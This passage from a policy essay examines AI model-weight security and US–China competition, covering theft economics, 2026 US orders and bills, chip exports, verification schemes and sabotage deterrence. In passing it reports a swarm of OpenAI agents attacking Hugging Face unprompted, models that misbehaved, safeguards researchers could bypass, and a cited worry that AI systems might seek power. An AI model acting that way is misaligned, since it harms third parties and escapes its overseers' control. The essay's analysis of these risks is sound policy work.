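| The chance of theft without better security is 20% | Never pays |
| A theft leaves a lead of four months | Never pays |

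In the last two cases, even perfect security would lose more of the lead than it saved. The loss also grows as the slowdown continues. After two years at 10 per cent, it would reach 2.4 months, though the company would have had two years of protection in return.

The lead is the only number in this calculation that has been publicly estimated from test results, and those estimates exclude unreleased models. Probably nobody outside the intelligence services has a good idea of how likely a theft is, and nobody knows how much a particular set of defences would reduce that likelihood. Any figure for the slowdown is a guess, and the lead left after a theft depends on whether the thief can improve the stolen model or use it for research.

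Aschenbrenner makes the choice look easier by comparing keeping 90 per cent of America's algorithmic progress with keeping none. That comparison is valid only if everything will be stolen without better security and nothing will be stolen with it. But the calculation covers only the lead over a rival state. Better security would also help keep models away from criminals and make sabotage harder, so it could be worthwhile even if it slightly reduced the lead.

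### Why no company wants to go first

Aschenbrenner calls security a tragedy of the commons, in which each company acts in its own interest and the country loses. A company that accepts slower research to improve security bears the whole delay, while everyone in the country benefits from the lower risk of theft.

Suppose three American companies have equally good models, and a spy who can't get into one will try the next. With the numbers above, and defences that would reduce the chance of theft to 20 per cent if everyone had them, the results would be:

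| Who improves security | Chance of theft | Country's expected lead | What happens to a company that improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 3.5 months | – |
| One company | 50% | 3.5 months | Falls 1.2 months behind its American competitors |
| All three | 20% | 4.0 months | Keeps pace with its American competitors |

A company that tightens security alone falls behind its competitors, and the country gains nothing if the spy can steal the same thing from another company. In practice, the company would get some benefit, since it has its own secrets to protect and would rather not be the victim. But Gekker and colleagues argue that each extra layer of security costs more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Companies will therefore tend to choose less security than the country would prefer.

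The framework that appears to be Google DeepMind's is consistent with this reasoning. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it recommends level 4 for models that can automate AI research, but adds that "this must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". That condition may be sensible, but if every company waits for the others, none will be ready when such a model arrives.

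Companies could agree on a common standard. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Task Force's draft, but it is not binding. A government could instead set the same minimum for every company, pay part of the cost or offer incentives. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach SL4 or SL5.

A security rule that applied to all American AI companies would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones, but it would not slow their Chinese competitors. The government would still have to judge whether the added protection was worth months of delay. A rule that required expensive measures with little effect on theft could shrink the lead it was meant to protect.

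## How have governments taken up the argument?

The last two American presidents made it policy to protect AI companies from foreign spies. They gave most of the work to government agencies and left the companies to decide how well to defend themselves. When the federal government did use the law against a leading AI company, in June 2026, it restricted who could use the company's models but did nothing to make them harder to steal.

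### Help for willing companies

Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* in October 2024. It committed the government to protecting American AI from foreign intelligence services "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities", which ties security to the competition about as directly as Aschenbrenner did. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Intelligence officials had 180 days to list the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to training methods. The memorandum offered companies help where necessary but gave them no new duties. It also made bringing in skilled foreigners a national security priority, which would be hard to combine with the nationality rules that SL5 might require.

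The Trump administration continued the policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, asking agencies to work with developers against hackers and disloyal employees and to write technical standards for high-security data centres. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes the plan as addressed mainly to the government. More than a year later, IFP was still urging CAISI and the NSA to write guidelines for protecting model weights, so the agencies had apparently not finished this work.

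In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its wider release if the model passes a classified threshold for cyber skills, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The order rules out compulsory licensing. It also makes protecting American intellectual property from theft a core aim, and sets conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk for any model a company shares, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive order promotes public private cooperation on AI innovation and security* (2026). The NSA has a key role in testing the models, and its deputy director wants access to "all" models, DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

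The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but reportedly declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks for its release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that a submitted model has to stay in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs and limits on which employees can access it. If so, a company that volunteers a model must guard it unusually well for up to 30 days, but a spy could still copy it before or after the review.

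Trump also replaced Biden's memorandum that June. The new one, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The agencies may share threat intelligence with companies, test their defences in joint exercises, and help them vet staff and strengthen data centres. This is much of the government help that Gekker and colleagues think companies need for SL5, but companies don't have to accept it. The memorandum orders baseline security practices only for the national security agencies.

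Michael Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the two June documents as a more cautious and "custodial" approach. That description fits how much officials now want to know about new models, but it fits less well with how little they require companies to do to guard against spies.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might look at a company's security, but the promise of internal controls does not set a standard for protecting AI systems from state attackers.

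### What companies must already do

Congress put a much stronger rule into the defence policy act for the 2026 fiscal year. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it, as Ferraro explains in *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The framework must cover weights, source code, training data and development methods. The most capable AI systems must be protected to a standard in line with that for national security systems, which have to withstand foreign intelligence services. The rule therefore comes close to requiring that these AI systems be able to withstand attacks by states.

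But Section 1513 applies to a company only through its contracts with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). If the Pentagon bought nothing from Anthropic, Section 1513 would not protect some of the world's most capable models, even though Chinese spies would want them just as much.

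State laws apply whether or not a company has government customers. California's SB 53 has covered developers of large frontier models since January 2026. It requires them to publish plans for managing risks and to report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The plan must describe how the company protects its unreleased model weights, but the company chooses the level of protection. A company that promised only SL2 and kept its promise would comply.

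SB 53 also treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company could therefore legally say nothing about a spy who copied its best model and kept the copy secret. Lohn calls the demands of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act "generic". Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier models. Auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises, which is useful even if the promises are modest.

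### Bills in Congress

Several bills would add to these rules:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is aimed at people who distil American models. Lohn, who gives it that name and says senators introduced it in April 2026, doubts that it has enough teeth to live up to its title.
- The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI. Giant FM's *U.S. Senators Young, Kelly introduce legislation to protect American AI innovation* gives theft and sabotage by foreign actors as its main concerns. SC Media adds that it would cover insiders and the theft of weights.
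- The AI Cyber Defense Act, from October 2026, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, develop voluntary standards against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.
- The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports.
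- The American AI Security Act, from September 2026, would require developers to let the NSA test powerful models before release. Mills says that the tests would look for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
- The Secure A.I. Development Act, from Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the NSA their model weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fines at no less than $100,000 a day.

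The two bills that give the NSA new powers focus mainly on what a model can do, and their published summaries mention no duty to protect models from spies. Warner's bill would also create a second copy of every frontier model's weights, held by an agency that has already lost some of its own hacking tools. However, his bill's wording suits the danger of theft well, because it covers any model that someone "could" modify to pose a serious risk (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), and a thief could do this by removing a model's refusals.

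Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again in a Congress where Democrats will control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor is already rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

### The order against Anthropic

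On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

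The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. According to press accounts, the department did so because an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards, then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

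The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Mills puts the group at roughly 100 companies and agencies. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

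Lutnick relied on a law about emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law because it restricted the mere use of a model. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet is not an export, and a bill to give the department power over such use was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

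The order conflated the two reasons for securing AI. The reported danger was misuse by anyone who knew how to bypass the safeguards, and an American criminal could do that as easily as a foreign one. A rule based on nationality makes more sense against a rival state. But Chinese developers had already used thousands of false accounts to reach Claude, and a Chinese intelligence officer would be unlikely to apply for access under his own name. The order also did not improve the protection of the weights.

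Officials were willing to shut down a leading company's best product overnight, which shows how seriously they take the danger. Their action may also have made the new review process less voluntary in practice, because a company that refuses to take part could fear a similar letter. On the day of the second letter, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners.

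### Chips for a rival

American policy on chips has been much looser. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two firms that the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. No deliveries had taken place by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China.

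If each of those chips had as much memory as an H200, they could have run more than 36,000 copies of a stolen model the size of Kimi K3, at two dozen chips per copy. A government that thought a stolen model would decide the competition would probably not have approved the sale. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, an argument that assumes a longer contest in which market share matters.

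IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the United States can use only about ten times as much. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and chips rented abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres.

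Members of both parties want to add tighter limits on chips to the defence policy act for 2027. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions, so Congress may well restrict the chips a thief would need to run a stolen model before it acts on the security of the model itself.

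### What Beijing protects

Lohn describes China's incentives to steal AI as mixed, because China is trying to acquire American technology while reducing its need for it. The government promotes Chinese chips even when this causes shortages, yet Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of American chips despite restrictions in both countries. The government has also attracted researchers to China with generous programmes and, Lohn says, coerced others.

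Chinese official documents mention both theft and dependence. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, lists model theft and tampering among the risks of AI. It also warns that other countries may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must rely on itself in AI and master core technologies such as advanced chips.

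Beijing has taken some steps to keep its technology at home. Since 2020, companies have needed permission to export certain algorithms, including the kind that recommends videos on TikTok. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. The Commerce Ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai could extend this protection to finished models.

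However, most Chinese developers still publish their best weights, which makes stealing them pointless. The Chinese government would be unlikely to allow this if it believed in keeping the best model exclusive. It may think it has little to lose while Chinese models trail American ones and free models win customers abroad. There is therefore stronger evidence that it fears dependence than that it fears theft, though that could change if a Chinese company took the lead.

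### Europe's general duty

The European Union has imposed the broadest legal duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The rule covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American companies, whether or not they work for the Pentagon.

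The EU's code of practice for these models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets out what this might involve. Each company that signs must say which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These attackers must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, along with any others the company expects. A company that expects Chinese intelligence to attack should therefore plan for it, but the code doesn't specify how strong the defence must be. The code exempts any model less capable than one people can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

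Britain has concentrated on finding out what models can do. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them by agreement with the companies and can't order anyone to protect model weights better. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the new name reflects a greater emphasis on crime and national security. AISI's work also depends on access to foreign companies' models. On its face, the American order of June 2026 applied to AISI's British staff as it did to other foreigners.

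### Allies who can lose access

Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the country producing it can withdraw within days. Losing access matters more as defenders come to rely on the models. They accept that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still result from poor basic security.

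An ally can't easily solve the problem by building its own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, after three years a country would have to spend 8 to 43 times as much to keep up. They recommend that smaller powers negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours and invest in skilled people. They also suggest running models on computers within their own borders, with open-weight models as insurance.

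Using open-weight models is the quickest of these measures. A ministry could keep a copy of Kimi K3 that nobody could switch off. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on them carries more political risk than people assume. The proposed China FIREWALL Act, which Mills describes, would ban Chinese open-weight models from American government systems, and the US government might press its allies to do the same. If China limited access to future models, an ally would keep its old copy but might not get a newer one.

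American officials fear losing access too, even though the companies are American. Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

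### Who should carry the duty?

Lohn wants AI companies to take more responsibility for securing their technology. He proposes that Congress refuse them public support unless they can give assurances that they can protect it. Public support here means financing and guarantees, energy and water for data centres, and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. He argues that taxpayers should not make sacrifices for American AI if China ends up with the benefits.

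Making government help with power and permits conditional on security would address the problem that no company wants to go first, because a company that slowed its research to improve security would get support that careless competitors would not. It would also avoid a general licensing system. But companies have to believe that the government would withhold its support. A government anxious to stay ahead of China may not want to deny power or permits to the company that keeps it ahead, and the company will know this. A company with enough money and electricity could also do without the support.

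It is also unclear what a company would have to show. RAND's higher security levels remain untested, so a company's written assurance might not prove that its defenses work. Congress could ask for SL5, the highest level, but no company can reach it for years. If Congress asked for a lower level, a company could qualify without being able to stop Chinese intelligence.

IFP's proposal starts with that missing standard. The defence department, intelligence agencies, CAISI and research organisations such as RAND would agree guidelines for SL4 and SL5, then test them in a government facility. IFP cites RAND's estimates that a small proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger version $277 million to $345 million. The larger version would cost about a third of the $1 billion that RAND assumes a state might spend on a top-priority attack. Government hackers could attack the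 facility to find out which defences fail, which would give companies evidence about what is worth buying.

A company that developed an especially dangerous model could also move the weights to the planned facility, but this would help only if it deleted its own copies or protected them equally well. The facility would run models rather than train them, so the company would still have to secure the site where it trained the next one. A secure building would also do little to protect the algorithmic insights in researchers' heads. And because guidelines aren't binding, a company could decide that it couldn't follow them and keep up with its competitors.

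The two proposals would work better together. The government would pay to find out which security measures work, and companies would pay to adopt them or lose public support. IFP's facility should come before any demand for SL4 or SL5, because a condition that nobody can check would reward the companies that make the best promises. Congress could ask for SL3 now, which Gekker and colleagues think companies could reach in about a year.

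The government could also require companies to report thefts now. Lohn suggests that CISA might be able to order this without a new law, as the Transportation Security Administration has ordered security measures for pipelines and railways. Reporting would cost far less than SL5 and could be confidential. Officials would at least know about the thefts that companies had discovered, which neither the June order nor California's law ensures.

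## Does tighter security calm the competition or sharpen it?

American governments have mostly left AI companies to decide how well to guard their models. Whether they should demand more depends partly on how China would react. Tighter security could calm the competition, because a country that doesn't have to fear theft can take more care over safety. It could also sharpen the competition, if Chinese leaders assume the worst because they can no longer see what American companies are building.

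### A lead to spend on safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner treats a lead in AI as a safety margin. He expects AI to automate its own development and improve very quickly, at which point researchers may need extra time to make sure they can still control it. A country that is a year or two ahead can stop to do that work, but not if its lead is only a month or two or a rival might steal its latest model next week.

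A simple mathematical model in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports part of this argument. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but it is then more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Teams have the most reason to take risks when a competitor is close behind, and a team that knows it is well ahead can be careful and still expect to win. The model leaves out theft, sabotage and agreements between the teams.

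Anthropic makes a similar case for the 12- to 24-month lead it wants. It argues that if Chinese developers were level with American ones, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. In its hopeful scenario for 2028, China doesn't get models comparable to that year's American ones until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules.

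By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was calling on AI companies to start using that room to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without anyone asking them to. He wrote that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

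Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. But he also warned, in a passage Qian quotes, that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. His plan therefore includes stronger protection against model theft and tighter limits on chips and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

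A small example shows how theft could upset such a plan. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year, while Chinese companies continue at full speed:

- If nobody steals anything, the two countries are level at the end of the year.
- If China steals the best American model at the start but can't improve it, they are also level at the end, because China's own research has caught up by then.
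- If China can build on the stolen model, it finishes the year six months ahead.

Theft therefore makes a slowdown much more dangerous if the thief can improve what it takes.

### If America slows down, does China?

The example assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this, because Chinese developers get some of their speed from following American ones. They can distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data a few months later for much less.

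One estimate puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones now, and says they would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. The second figure relies on work by IFP. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if AI progress depends on compute as it has in the past. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that gap. The evidence for this is thin, and part of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, which were an easy case for distillation.

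If these figures are roughly right, American companies could hold each new model back for another six months without losing much ground, since Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

Holding models back makes stealing them more rewarding, so delaying their release depends more on good security than slowing research does. But if security stopped distillation and theft completely, China's pace would no longer depend on America's. The American lead would grow, perhaps to more than a year, but each month of American delay would then shorten it by a month.

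In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) bases the case for slowing down on America's lead in chips. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a comparable Chinese one. With equally capable models, this might let the American company do research 1.9 times as fast. The speed advantage is smaller than the computing advantage because extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

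If the same relationship holds at other scales, the American company could cut its research compute from 3.5 times to twice the Chinese company's and still work about 1.4 times as fast. That would reduce its research compute by more than 40 per cent but slow its work by only a quarter. The argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips while American companies did not, or if export controls failed, and Parrack considers both possibilities.

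A spy can't copy a data centre full of chips, so this part of the American lead is safe from theft. Parrack still thinks security matters, and calls the lead in research "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight. Amodei wants to protect the lead so that companies can slow down, but Parrack also wants them to slow down to give them time to improve security.

### Would Washington use the time?

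A protected lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. President Trump has rejected the idea of using the lead this way, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, who used to run his AI policy, estimated that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours).

A larger lead might not make the United States more willing to slow down. Qian reports that several people in Washington told her that tighter export controls and less distillation would make the country more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay doesn't offer much of an answer either, since he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". If no lead is ever enough, better security will give the United States a safety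 margin that it never uses.

American companies also compete with one another. A company that is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of its nearest American competitor still has reason to hurry. Amodei's second step is meant to address this, but he admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

AI companies have shown some signs of restraint. Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, and OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled a release after its models misbehaved. Parrack counts these interruptions as evidence that a steadier pace might delay companies very little, because OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failures. The interruptions are weaker evidence that a company would slow down before anything went wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further, proposing laws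 that would limit how fast companies can let AI improve itself. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators in the meantime.

### What an agreement would need

The United States and China could also slow down together. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei considers a global agreement to pause development unlikely. A less ambitious deal might limit the size of training runs or require each country to test its models before using them widely.

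Such deals are hard to enforce if models can be stolen. Suppose both countries agree to run a dangerous model only under supervision, and inspectors watch the data centre that holds it. If somebody has copied the weights, the copy can run elsewhere without the inspectors noticing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests keeping the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring everything the model does there. It lists protection against theft among the measures that governments need to start early.

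They also describe how governments could check other promises:

- **Where the chips are.** Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could start immediately if both countries let them in. Future chips might report their own location, but only if their owners couldn't tamper with them.
- **Whether a large training run is under way.** Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers questions sends out only text. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside could still answer questions, but would be of little use in a large training run.
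- **Whether a test used the right model.** Protected hardware could run only code that both sides had approved, and show that the tested model was the same one the company uses.

The slow connection in the second example would also make the weights harder to steal, since it works like the limit in the draft SL5 standard. Security and verification can therefore share some equipment. But most of the methods are years from ready, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a well-equipped state.

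Inspections also conflict with secrecy. An inspector who can check what a data centre is doing may learn how a company trains its models, and a Chinese inspector might be a spy. Scher and Thiergart discuss ways to check a claim without revealing the secrets behind it, such as repeating part of a training run at a site that both countries trust. Such a site would be difficult to build, and each country would suspect the other of bugging it.

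Good security might also remove the need for a deal. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that if strict chip controls and very strong protection of weights kept the American lead intact, the United States could control frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a while. That period could be short, since Chinese models are about six months behind.

### When a rival can't see in

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a common problem between states. One state arms itself out of fear, its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for defence and arms itself too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is mildest when defensive measures are easy to tell apart from offensive ones.

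Stopping Chinese spies from copying an American company's model weights is almost purely defensive, since China loses only what it hoped to steal. But the same defences also stop the spies from seeing what the model can do. Chinese officials might be unable to tell whether a company working under SL5 rules was protecting a product or building a weapon.

Secrecy can also attract attention. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had published. He noticed that American physicists had stopped writing about fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on British research, so his letter may not have made much difference. But the secrecy Szilard had wanted, which hid the Americans' results, also helped reveal that they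 were working on a bomb.

Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview may have had a similar effect. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". This is one person's reaction, and Anthropic chose it to support its own case, but it suggests that a model can alarm Chinese experts even when they can't use it.

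"Racing to the Precipice," by contrast, models a race in which teams take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that it might win by skipping some safety precautions. If this is true of states, secrecy could slow the race down. But the result depends on the teams being unable to attack or bargain with each other, and both countries can do both.

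Some policies that people group with security, such as chip controls and sanctions on Chinese AI companies, are also much more provocative than locking a building, because they take away things that China had or could have bought. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing could respond by restricting rare earths, metals used in missiles and drones. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who points out that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A government that wanted to protect AI companies without starting a trade war would do better to begin by securing their buildings and networks.

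### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear of a rival's AI could produce a stable balance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. It would work like this:

1. A state learns, mainly through spying, that a rival is close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else.
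2. It feels threatened whether the rival keeps control of the AI or loses it, so it prepares to sabotage the project.
3. It could start with secret cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, go as far as attacking the data centres or their power supply.
4. The rival knows this and believes that its project would not survive, so it doesn't try.

They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, since states already have the means and the motive, and deny that they are calling for attacks. To keep the balance stable, they suggest that states could make clear which steps would lead to which response, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

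Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of understandings not to fortify data centres, which would conflict with tighter security. They see a parallel with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. The suggestion fits their view that AI companies need not be able to keep out Chinese intelligence.

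MAIM requires each side to remain open to sabotage, and also to observation, since a state can't respond to a project it doesn't know about. It does not require either side to let the other steal its models. In practice the three are hard to separate, because a spy who can get into a company's network to watch a training run may also be able to copy the model or damage it. Very good network security would therefore prevent the quieter forms of sabotage, but it would not stop a missile from hitting the cooling equipment outside. A rival that still wanted to stop the project would have fewer choices, and the ones left would be the most likely to start a war.

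The loss of information could be just as dangerous. Suppose Chinese leaders think an American bid for dominance would harm them ten times as much as the consequences of attacking a data centre. An attack then makes sense to them if they put the chance of such a bid above 10 per cent.

| What Chinese leaders know | Bids are under way 15% of the time | Bids are under way 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
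| They can see every project | They attack only real bids | They attack only real bids |
| They can see nothing and rely on the average | They always attack, and are wrong 85% of the time | They never attack, so nothing deters a bid |

Real leaders would be less mechanical and would probably spend more on their own AI before bombing anyone. Still, the example shows that secrecy can damage deterrence either by provoking needless attacks or by making the threat empty.

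Critics doubt that the balance would hold even without tighter security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". MAIM won't deter a government that has never heard of it or doesn't take it seriously. The paper also predicts that any such balance would be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. As dangerous models require fewer chips, developers can hide their work more easily and saboteurs have more places to search.

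A longer stalemate could bring its own dangers. According to *Against racing to AGI*, states would want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and watched for cheating by the other, and building such systems for several years might make it more likely that some of the systems would seek power for themselves. But the paper accepts that an open race is dangerous too, because it also raises the risk of war.

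*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of one of the problems. It agrees that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it, but points out that governments could deliberately make both easier, for example by letting inspectors in. It still expresses considerable uncertainty about whether mutual threats of sabotage are likely and how stable they would be.

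The criticism about belief seems to me the hardest to answer at present. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly what kind of AI project it would attack, so neither has made a threat that could deter anyone.

### Talking about a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then at the University of Cambridge, warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that describing AI as a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing. The description makes other countries feel insecure and makes cooperation look naive, which may start a real race. Developers would then have more reason to neglect safety, and the risk of conflict would rise. Winning could also be dangerous, because it might give a small group enormous power.

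The clearest precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders made the claim more believable by boasting about their missiles, and harder to disprove by keeping the real number secret. By late 1961 better intelligence, including satellite photographs, had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

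Qian thinks something like this is happening with AI. She examines six popular reasons for believing that China is winning or about to catch up, and finds most of them irrelevant or badly informed. For instance, she disputes the claim that China has an advantage in data because its government collects so much. Developers in both countries begin by training on largely the same public web pages, only about 1.1 per cent of which are in Chinese, and Chinese companies have little reason to share their data with one another. She concludes that the fear of losing makes people overreact to evidence that seems to confirm it.

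Chinese reactions to American proposals also show how rhetoric can undermine an offer to cooperate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's essay an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Amodei had proposed working with China on safety but had also asked for the largest possible lead over it. Anthropic's paper objects to the word "race" but also calls for a "commanding" American lead, so the objection is unlikely to reassure a reader in Beijing.

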